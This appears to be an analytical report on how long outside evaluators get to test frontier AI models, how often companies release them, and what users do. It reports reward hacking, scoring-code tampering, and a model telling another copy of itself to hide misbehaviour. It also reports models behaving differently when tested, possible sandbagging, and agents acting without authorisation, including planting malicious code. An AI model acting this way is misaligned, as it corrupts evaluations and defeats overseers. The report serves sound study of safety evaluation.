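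The survey also shows that an evaluation window can be measured up to a model's internal use rather than its public release. OpenAI put GPT-5 into broad internal use before its external tests had finished, whereas xAI said it completed its tests before such use. A four-week window before public release may start too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work.

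### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK institute had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1. Growing haste doesn't explain the last case, because there was time for external testing, and METR had ten business days with the model. According to the *Financial Times*, as ITPro relates, Anthropic declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 while granting access to similar US organisations.

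Anthropic had not explained the decision when the story was published. UK officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Ticong notes that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it.

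An incident in the institute's own tests may also have strained relations. A few weeks before the launch, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cybersecurity testing, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls on them. Neither side has publicly connected this to Mythos 5.1.

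The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests that this may have been a single decision rather than a policy. Tests of other Anthropic models support that reading. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Opus 5, released in July, for hacking ability and misbehaviour. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that it later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, the episode shows that a developer can skip voluntary pre-release testing entirely for reasons unrelated to the launch schedule.

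### How often companies release models

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. The count leaves out image and video models and treats several models launched on the same day as one release. Segreto checked the dates against the companies' announcements and then calculated the average number of days between releases:

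| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |

The figures in the top row fall partly because more companies began releasing flagship models. Across the industry, a new flagship now comes out about every week, but no single company releases them nearly that often.

Segreto describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as halving their release intervals each year. That is accurate for Anthropic, but OpenAI's latest drop, from 52 days to 35, is only a third. Google's interval grew in 2026, and by July Meta had gone fifteen months without a new frontier language model. If users' impatience mainly determined release dates, we might expect all four companies to speed up, since they want the same users. The slower pace at Google and Meta is weak evidence against that explanation,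 because both might have wanted to release more often but had nothing ready.

Segreto also argues that any company that slows down will lose revenue to its rivals within a quarter, but offers no supporting data. Meta's long gap between releases would be a natural test of this claim.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a release. Between 28 May and 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched at least five models, an average of one every 24 days: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. But the two Fable models, which belong to Anthropic's most capable class, came out 84 days apart, so a customer who wanted only the strongest model waited that long for a new one. A safety team responsible for every model received a new one every three or four weeks.

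A model's release date can be unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and the public got the model on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. The interval before GPT-6 Astra's first release, on 3 September, is therefore 69 days counted from the preview or 56 counted from the public release. The choice of date also affects the evaluation window, because OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during the preview. A window that ends on 26 June leaves out the 13 days of testing before the public release.

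Releases have become more frequent partly because they have become smaller. Segreto notes that companies used to save their improvements for an annual flagship and now also release improvements between flagships. Users get improvements sooner without research having to speed up, and testers should have less to examine in each release. But companies can make this change only once, so it can't keep shortening the intervals.

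### Windows and intervals side by side

Comparing windows from the same evaluator and company removes some of the confusion. Very few such comparisons are possible:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average release interval | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |
| METR's time with OpenAI models, to its findings | 6–12 days | 7–22 days | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's average release interval | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
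| METR's time with Anthropic models | Not disclosed | About 7 days | 10 business days |
| UK institute's time with Anthropic models | Not disclosed | 7–8 days | 3 working days, then none |

Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's release interval halved, while METR generally got more time with its models. METR also got more time with Anthropic's models as Anthropic released more often, but the UK institute got less. The evidence on whether frequent releases reduce testing time is therefore mixed.

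Individual releases don't settle the matter either. Opus 4.5 came out 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute had eight days to test it. Opus 4.6 came out after a longer interval, 73 days after Opus 4.5, but the institute had three working days to test it.

METR's six days with o1-preview took up about 6% of OpenAI's average interval between releases that year. Even in 2026, a four-week testing window would fit within the average interval at either company. The number of releases alone therefore did not force either company to limit outside testing to a week. A more likely constraint is the time between finishing a model and launching it, which can be short at any release rate.

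The dates can't show why companies leave so little time at that stage. Companies may be under pressure from users, rivals or investors, or they may see no need for a longer outside test.

The lack of a clear pattern is also only weak evidence that frequent releases are harmless. The table has about a dozen reasonably precise windows, so fewer than one in five of the flagships that Segreto counts has a published figure. These are not a random sample, since a company might publish a window because it is proud of the length, and an evaluator might mention one to complain. Models can also now work on a task for many hours, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover less of what a model can do than a week did in 2024. The harm is better measured by what evaluators missed for lack of time than by the number of days they had.

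### When evaluators run out of capacity

An evaluator's schedule depends on every company whose models it tests. As with a single company's testers, its average workload is the testing window divided by the release interval. This is Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, and it holds for any pattern of arrivals as long as the averages stay steady. An evaluator that receives a new model every 19 days and tests each one for 28 days has an average of about 1.5 models (28/19) under test.

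With Segreto's figures for all seven companies, an evaluator that gave every flagship the 28 calendar days in the EU standard would have had this workload:

| Year | Days between releases | Models under test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 29 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 3.5 |

An evaluator that tested every flagship model would need almost five times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2023 to test each one for the same length of time. If it could handle only one model at a time, the longest window it could offer every flagship would have fallen from 38 days to 8. Most of the windows disclosed since late 2025 are about eight days long. This may be a coincidence, since no evaluator tests every model, but a short window can reflect a shortage of testers as well as a company's deadline.

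Evaluators can also test fewer models. METR lists nine evaluation reports from 2025, a year in which Segreto counts 24 flagship releases. Three of the nine covered Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. For 2026, METR lists two reports, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also carried out longer risk assessments in February and March and from August to October. METR accepts access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations, so rising sales of AI models don't automatically pay for more METR staff.

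Average release intervals don't show how busy evaluators are in particular weeks. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, so an evaluator that wanted four weeks with each would have been testing both for almost all of August, even if July had been quiet.

More users willing to wait would not necessarily solve this. If every company kept its release rate but moved from one-week to four-week testing windows, four times as many models would be under test at once, and evaluators would need correspondingly more staff and computers. Without them, the EU code's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator could apply more often. Fewer releases, more evaluators, or an agreement to fully test only substantially new models would ease the load.

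### Faster research as a rival explanation

Companies may also release models more often because they can build them faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

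If a company releases a model after a certain amount of progress, doubling the speed of progress halves the release interval, even if users are no more impatient. Anthropic's average interval fell by about half between 2025 and 2026, from 55 days to 29. The match is only rough, because Segreto's figures end in July and METR's assessment describes October. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

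The acceleration METR measured can't explain the first halving of Anthropic's release interval, from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025, because most of that period falls within the slower stretch METR uses as its baseline. Smaller steps between models could explain it, as could pressure from rivals or users.

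## What evaluators could and could not do in the time they had

Outside evaluators have found serious weaknesses in a model within hours, but they have also finished weeks of testing with important questions still open. Whether they would find more with extra time depends on how they used it. They could design a new test or check a repaired safeguard, but more time alone would not answer questions that require access or methods they lack.

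### When evaluators ran out of time

GPT-4's testers had six months before the release and discovered some concerning abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). If so, even the four weeks in the EU code would have been too short to find them. The testers are anonymous, though, and TechBriefly doesn't describe the abilities or say how much of the two months the testers spent working. Once someone has written a test for a danger that took two months to discover, checking the next model for it may take only an afternoon. The GPT-4 case is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to find new dangers than of how long routine testing takes.

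TechBriefly also reports that some testers had less than a week to test o3, and that one of them called this "reckless". METR, which had longer, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. In one task, o3 had to write faster code for a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the program that scored the code's speed.

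METR could not rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities. It saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but hidden abilities might not show up there, and detecting them reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR had complained of having too little time, but a few more weeks with the same outputs might not have answered this question.

Apollo Research could not reach a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, according to thezvi. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was getting harder to tell whether a model was well aligned or just responding to the test. Apollo was working on measures that would be more reliable when a model detects them. More time would have helped only if Apollo could have used it to develop such measures.

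thezvi considers the UK AI Security Institute's three working days with Opus 4.6 too short for anything but limited automated tests. The institute still learned something. It found that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than Opus 4.5 to sabotage safety research. The new model also mentioned being in a test less often, but was better at recognising one when asked. The institute had tested Opus 4.5 a few months earlier, so it could probably reuse much of that work.

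Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment. Five days later it published a report on the risk of sabotage, which METR (2026) reviewed. In the report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals. Its grounds included external testing, simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals and monitoring of pilot use. The missing Apollo assessment therefore left a gap in the external testing, one of several kinds of evidence.

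The UK institute rated GPT-5.5 the best model yet at individual hacking tasks, which made its safeguards especially important. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in only six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that in its own campaign with outside testers the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking, but the institute could not verify this itself.

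Evaluators had enough time to find the weakness, but nobody independent of OpenAI's programme confirmed the repair. Transformer doesn't explain why. The institute may have run out of time, or it may not have had a working copy of the final system. Even a four-week window would have left the repair unconfirmed if it had ended with the institute's first report. Evaluators need some time after the company responds, even if only a few days.

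### What needs more than three weeks

Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting, existing red-teaming methods and public benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate a model's abilities. Evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special tools or rerun tests that failed in that time. With longer, they can do all of this, and can also correct false alarms by checking whether worrying results hold up.

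This argument is plausible, but Charnock and colleagues base it on published evaluations and earlier research, not on a count of what evaluators found each week. They also assume that staff numbers stay the same, so a longer window in their comparison always means more hours of expert work. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit a larger team could get in a shorter time.

Simple arithmetic shows why reruns matter. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss the misbehaviour is:

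chance of missing it = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If o3's true rate of tampering on the graphics-chip task was 5 in 24, an evaluator with time for only three runs would have had about a 50% chance of seeing none. With 24 runs, the chance falls below 1%. Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to find. If a model does something in 1% of runs, an evaluator will miss it 37% of the time with 100 runs and 5% of the time with 300. With more computers, evaluators can do more runs in the same number of days, and software can help them pick out the suspicious ones. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs.

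That evaluation also shows that unfinished work doesn't always matter. METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with a different scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, citing infrastructure reasons, but the model seemed to do worse with them.

METR also rechecked its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither check changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds it assessed.

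METR did not assess whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI. It said a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the company. It also relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Extra days of running software tasks would not have tested those assurances.

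Deeper access to a model can sometimes make up for a shorter testing period. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an evaluator who can see those probabilities can estimate how often the model would give a particular answer without asking it hundreds of times. But Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access, so a company can't fully compensate for a one-week window by providing it.

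### The case for short tests

Many tests may be unnecessary because their results are predictable. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These covered only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they tried to predict the rest, the way a film site predicts how you would rate a film you haven't seen.

After some rescaling, their method estimates the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as:

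score ≈ *μ* + *a*ₘ + *c*_b + *u*ₘ₁*v*_b₁ + *u*ₘ₂*v*_b₂

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ₘ is how strong the model generally is, and *c*_b is how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms allow for some models being relatively better at some kinds of benchmark. Two terms are enough because scores tend to rise and fall together. Two factors explained more than 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks they shared.

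With scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, the method recovered a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is somewhat flattering, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted the known scores as errors of zero. They also ran a more realistic test on 27 models, letting the method learn only from models released earlier:

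| Scores known for the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Known scores again count as errors of zero, so part of the improvement is automatic. Still, an error of about five points is not large for this kind of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more. A full set of tests can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, so a company could reasonably skip some of them.

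OpenAI says automation has made testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, has said the company balances speed and thoroughness well, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also says the checkpoints it tests are almost identical to the final models, though a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice.

Evaluators can sometimes get a conclusive result in the first few days. One universal jailbreak proves that a safeguard has failed, and the institute found one for GPT-5.5 after six hours. More attacks on the same version might have uncovered other weaknesses, but OpenAI already knew it had to make changes. A week of failed attacks, however, doesn't prove that a safeguard works, so extra time is most useful when early tests find nothing and the company is about to rely on that result.

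There is also a little direct evidence that later checking sometimes changes results only slightly. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. It found 11 more suspect answers in a version of the test where several AI agents work together. When it reran those questions, a month after launch, the model's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But BrowseComp measures a useful skill, so this small correction is weak evidence about how many dangerous behaviours testers missed.

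### What predicted scores leave out

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores, mainly from tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and the use of software tools. Their method works best when a benchmark closely resembles others and a model closely resembles earlier ones, and its errors grew when they removed the most similar benchmarks or models from the data. They kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. A new test for a new danger has no past scores, so the method can't predict its result.

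Even on familiar tests, the median error can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Half of the predictions are off by at least that much, and some may be much worse. Suppose a company applies stricter safeguards to any model that scores at least 80% on a biology test. It can probably skip the test if the predicted score is 40%, but if the prediction is 76%, an ordinary error could mean the model would actually reach 80%.

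Many safety findings aren't scores. The institute's jailbreak was a specific way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and METR found o3's tampering by examining what the model did. Without that examination, o3's successful cheating would have raised its score and looked like skill.

Predictions could, however, help testers decide where to spend their time. If a model does much worse on a dangerous task than testers would predict from its other results, it may be hiding what it can do. thezvi considers looking for such mismatches a better defence against deliberate underperformance than Anthropic's direct tests for it. He found it suspicious that Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology tasks, from 52% to 60% on one, but less on dangerous ones. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a badly designed test, and testers need time to find the cause.

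The research on predictable scores supports running fewer familiar tests, but it doesn't show that the whole testing period should be shorter. A company that saves three days on benchmarks could give those days to people looking for failures that no benchmark covers.

Running the same tests for longer can also be useless if a model has become too capable for them. Anthropic reported that most of its automated tests of Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research could no longer rule out the next level of danger, so it relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. At first, five of them thought the model could replace one of Anthropic's researchers, either already or with three months of further work. When Anthropic contacted them, all five said they had meant something different or had become more pessimistic about the model. Another week with the old tests would have added nothing,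 but a few months might have been enough to build harder ones that gave firmer evidence than the survey.

### When the model recognises the test

Extra runs reduce random error, and quadrupling their number roughly halves the uncertainty in an average. But they don't correct the bias that arises when a model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. With enough recognisable tests, evaluators would get a very precise estimate of 1%, which is a fifth of the rate in ordinary tasks.

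METR met a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
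|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. More runs might narrow the interval for any one way of counting, but METR still would not know which way was right. For a better answer, it would have to repair the tasks that the model could exploit or write new ones. METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

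METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR might become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour from a future model, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may hide evidence of worse behaviour.

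It is unclear how much test recognition distorts the results. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test. thezvi reports that the model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. This suggests a real but limited distortion. The true distortion could be larger, because the technique mainly stopped the model from mentioning the test and had less effect on whether it recognised the test.

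Time still helps if evaluators use it to make tests more realistic. They can do much of that work before a new model arrives, so an evaluator with steady funding might learn more in one week than an unprepared one would in four.

### Measuring the value of an extra week

None of these cases compares what the same team finds in one week and in four. The GPT-4 testers' account comes closest, but it gives only a rough date for one set of discoveries. The flaw-discovery formula assumes that findings become rarer as testing continues. That seems reasonable for a fixed set of tests, but a new method might produce many findings in the fourth week.

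Evaluators could publish the date of each serious finding, along with the staff hours and computing power they had used by then. They could also record whether the finding changed the model, its safeguards or its release date. If nearly all the findings that led to changes came in the first week, the case for longer testing windows would be weaker. But the log would not include anything that evaluators never had time to look for.

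Testing the same version for several more weeks after release would help fill that gap. If evaluators then found a serious problem with methods they had before launch, that would be evidence that the original window was too short, whereas a problem they found only with new methods would suggest a lack of preparation. Companies would have to keep the released version available for this testing even after they replaced it.

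Two teams working separately could also estimate how many flaws both had missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about 6 remain. If the estimated number remaining were still high after four weeks, that would be a reason to keep testing. But the calculation assumes that the teams' findings are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. A model that recognised both teams' tests could hide the same flaws from both, which would make the estimate too low.

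## What users do and say about new releases

The claim that user demand shortens safety testing assumes that users expect frequent releases. But "user demand" can mean at least four things, and each would put different pressure on a company that is considering another month of testing:

| Kind of demand | What another month of testing would cost the company |
|---|---|
| Wanting a better or cheaper model | A month of extra sales, though users may accept the wait if the model is good |
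| Switching when a better model appears | Customers, if a rival has a better model that month |
| Expecting releases on a regular rhythm | Goodwill, even if no rival has anything better |
| Wanting a familiar model to stay | Nothing, as long as the old model keeps running |

There is good evidence that developers and businesses switch models quickly, and that many of them want cheaper models more than the newest ones. There is little sign that they want releases on a regular schedule. Most chatbot users hardly appear in the data.

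### Who the usage data covers

Most of the figures come from three companies. Vercel and OpenRouter sell developers access to many companies' models through a single connection and count the tokens that pass through it. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Ramp provides payment cards to businesses and uses their bills to estimate how much they spend on each model.

Vercel's and OpenRouter's customers are probably quicker to switch models than most developers, because those who plan to use one model for years have little reason to use either service. Both companies also benefit if people believe that the best model keeps changing. Ramp doesn't sell access to models, so it is a useful check on the other two.

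Ordinary people appear in this data only indirectly. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers more than 200,000 teams, classed 63% of its tokens in April 2026 as coming from consumer applications. But the developers of those applications chose the models, and someone using a homework app may not know which model it uses.

Much of the traffic doesn't come directly from people. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. By November, accounts that behaved like AI agents sent 79% of the tokens, up from 19% a year earlier, but made only 21% of the requests.

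OpenRouter's users also do different work from ChatGPT's consumer users. The company's earlier study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026), found that programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that programming accounted for only about 4% of consumer users' messages. Programming requests are long, so counting tokens instead of messages exaggerates the difference, but the two groups are clearly different.

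### How quickly customers switch

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the traffic to Anthropic's Sonnet models on Vercel by its first full month. Claude Opus 4.7 was taking traffic from Opus 4.6 at a similar pace. The older versions were still available, so these customers didn't have to switch.

Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that, by November 2026, AI models in Vercel's data had a half-life of six weeks and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. At a steady rate, a model would keep a quarter of its traffic after twelve weeks and about 6% after twenty-four.

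Part of this apparent switching may be growth. Vercel's token volume rose by 20% in May 2026 and 29% in June, or about 55% over the two months. If existing customers had all kept using the same models and all the added traffic had gone to new ones, the new models would have carried about 35% of June's tokens. Growth at that rate would halve an old model's share of traffic in about three months even if nobody left it. The six-week half-life is shorter than that, so customers must be switching, but perhaps less than the half-life alone implies.

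The half-life also depends on how often companies release models. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship every four or five weeks. If all their customers always used the latest version, each model would lose its traffic after about that long. The same customers would use each model for about six months if the companies released two a year. A short half-life therefore shows that customers accept frequent releases, but not that they asked for them.

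Ramp's billing data suggests similar switching among businesses that had not chosen a service built for it. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Ramp could assign 63% of the spending to the ten models listed, and about two-thirds of that 63% went to models released since 28 May.

Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that the share of teams that used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, on its first day was more than twice the first-day share for any other recent model. This shows curiosity about Jev but not how many teams switched to it, because a team that sent one test question is counted the same as a team that moved all its work to the model.

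Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows the same difference for GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Daily token use grew about 50-fold in the two weeks after launch, but the number of customers grew even faster, so many of them were probably testing the model on small amounts of work.

Many users also stop using a model soon after they first try it. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first used a model, then counted how many still used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The groups with the highest retention, such as those that started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, still had about 40% of their members in the fifth month. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compares this with roughly 80% for Facebook and Instagram and 90% for business software,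 though he calls the software figure an aggressive assumption. The true figures for models may be higher, because a user who left OpenRouter to buy the same model directly from its developer would count as lost.

### Would they have left without the new model?

Fast adoption of a new model doesn't show that customers would have left if the company had released it later. A business that moves from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 remains Anthropic's customer, and it might have kept using Sonnet 4.5 if Sonnet 4.6 had come out a month later. Changing versions on Vercel only requires a change of settings, so even a slight improvement can lead everyone to switch.

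A company deciding whether to extend testing needs to know how many customers would go to a rival in the meantime, and usage data offers some clues. OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel tripled between March and April 2026, after it released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a launch can win a company business. But total spending was growing quickly, so OpenAI may have won new work without taking much from rivals. Anthropic's share was 61% in April, 65% in May and 61% in June, even though its rivals kept releasing models.

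Vercel's largest customers could easily leave an AI provider whose next model is late. Teams that make more than 10 million requests a month regularly use an average of 35 models, and Vercel says they can move traffic away from a provider within hours. Because they can return just as easily, a provider that loses such a customer to a rival for four weeks loses four weeks of sales to that customer and can win the work back when it launches its model.

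Some losses could last longer if OpenRouter is right about why users stay with a model. OpenRouter thinks those who stay are often people for whom the model was the first to do some valuable job well enough. They build their systems around it and then have little reason to switch. For example, people who first used GPT-4o mini in its launch month stayed much longer than those who came later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's new model would earn 100 units a week from customers who could also use a rival's model, and the rival launches four weeks earlier. If customers switch freely, the delay costs the company 400 units. If 40% of them stay with the rival for the rest of the first five months, the company loses another 40 units a week for about 18 weeks, which brings the total to about 1,120 units, nearly three times as much.

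OpenRouter inferred this explanation from usage patterns and did not ask customers why they stayed. It also picked out the loyal groups after seeing the data. Other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, had no loyal early group. The explanation therefore gives companies much less reason to hurry with a routine update than with a model that can do something new, but testers know least about the dangers of models with new abilities.

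### Cheaper models and newer models

Price explains some of the fastest switching, much of which has been towards open-weight models. Because anyone can download and run these models, many companies compete to offer them cheaply. On Vercel, they handled 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share reached 56% in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2% that month. *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (Vercel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens to 17% in one month.

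The same shift happened on OpenRouter, where open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. However, closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Companies that sell expensive models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, can keep most of the revenue even after losing most of the token volume, so the token figures overstate the commercial pressure on them.

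Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and use in 2025. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheap models are often worse, which hides the effect of price. To measure that effect, we would need to see how use of the same model changes when its price changes. The growth of open-weight models in 2026 suggests that many customers care about price once a cheap model is good enough.

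Businesses have been slower to adopt the most expensive new models. Claude Fable 5 was adopted quickly at first in June 2026, with 22 requests on Vercel for every 100 to Opus 4.8 after four days. But in August, Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that Fable's share of businesses' spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11%. Willison's figure for July is 8%, though the two may count spending differently. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* also says businesses adopted Fable more slowly than expected. US export controls, which took the model offline for more than half of its first month, may be part of the reason. Anthropic had also released Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable 5 at half the price.

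Fortune (2026) reported that the share of business use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that 45% was still higher than at the start of July. It adds that cheaper standard models were driving the growth in use, and that the price businesses paid per token had fallen by 41% since March.

*Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) compared usage of the most popular models on OpenRouter with their scores on an index of model ability. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best model on the list. As Tunguz points out, this leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, who may want the best model most. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported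 that developers were losing interest in the most advanced models.

Demand for cheaper models does not have to shorten the testing of the most dangerous ones. A company can release a small, inexpensive model that adds no new abilities and keep testing its strongest model for longer. But low prices can draw users to developers such as DeepSeek, for which the Future of Life Institute found no record of external testing. Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

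### Model fatigue

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI released new models. CNBC interviewed people who have to keep up with these launches, and IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) summarised the interviews in Chinese. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI start-up Runpod, said "model fatigue" had become a real problem. Lu was excited by the new technology but thought companies were under pressure to keep attracting attention.

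Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the AI company Clockwork Systems, said that comparing models uses scarce computing power, so if the company wanted to evaluate ten for a task, it might test only five. For a customer like this, more frequent releases can mean more models it has no time to try. Still, Vasudevan thought even small updates mattered.

The views of these few executives don't show how common the feeling is. Ramp's figures for July 2026 suggest that some businesses skip releases. Businesses in the data spent four times as much on Opus 4.6, which came out in February, as on its successor, Opus 4.7. Most customers who had adopted Opus 4.7 had probably moved on to Opus 4.8 by then, while another group had stayed with 4.6. A company could release half as many versions without disappointing the customers who stayed with 4.6.

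Big improvements are also much rarer than new models. By Tunguz's count, the major developers released about 20 models a month from November 2025, but large jumps in the best score on the index came only about every three and a half months. Customers who cared only about those jumps would need to reconsider their choice of model three or four times a year.

Customers might still value regular releases as a sign that a company is keeping up. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that AI model developers keep reminding customers that they are advancing at least as fast as their rivals. A business choosing a supplier for several years might find that reassuring, even if it never uses most of the releases.

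When customers leave a company during a delay, we can't easily tell whether they left because it missed its usual release date or because a rival had a better model. One way to test this would be to find a company that missed its date while its rivals released nothing new, then see whether its customers left. But some company releases a new flagship about every week, so such periods hardly exist.

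### Chatbot users and the return of GPT-4o

Chatbot users often get a new model because the company changes the default. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. The new system could switch automatically, when needed, to a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then published figures suggesting that people had rarely made that choice themselves. Before the change, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. Within days, those shares rose to 7% and 24%. Free users had only limited access to reasoning models before, so not all of them were ignoring a better option. But use rose sharply once people no longer had to choose, so it is hard to believe that most of them had been waiting impatiently for a particular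 model.

Some users strongly preferred GPT-4o and wanted it back. They complained that GPT-5 was colder, or that it disrupted workflows they had built around the older model. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

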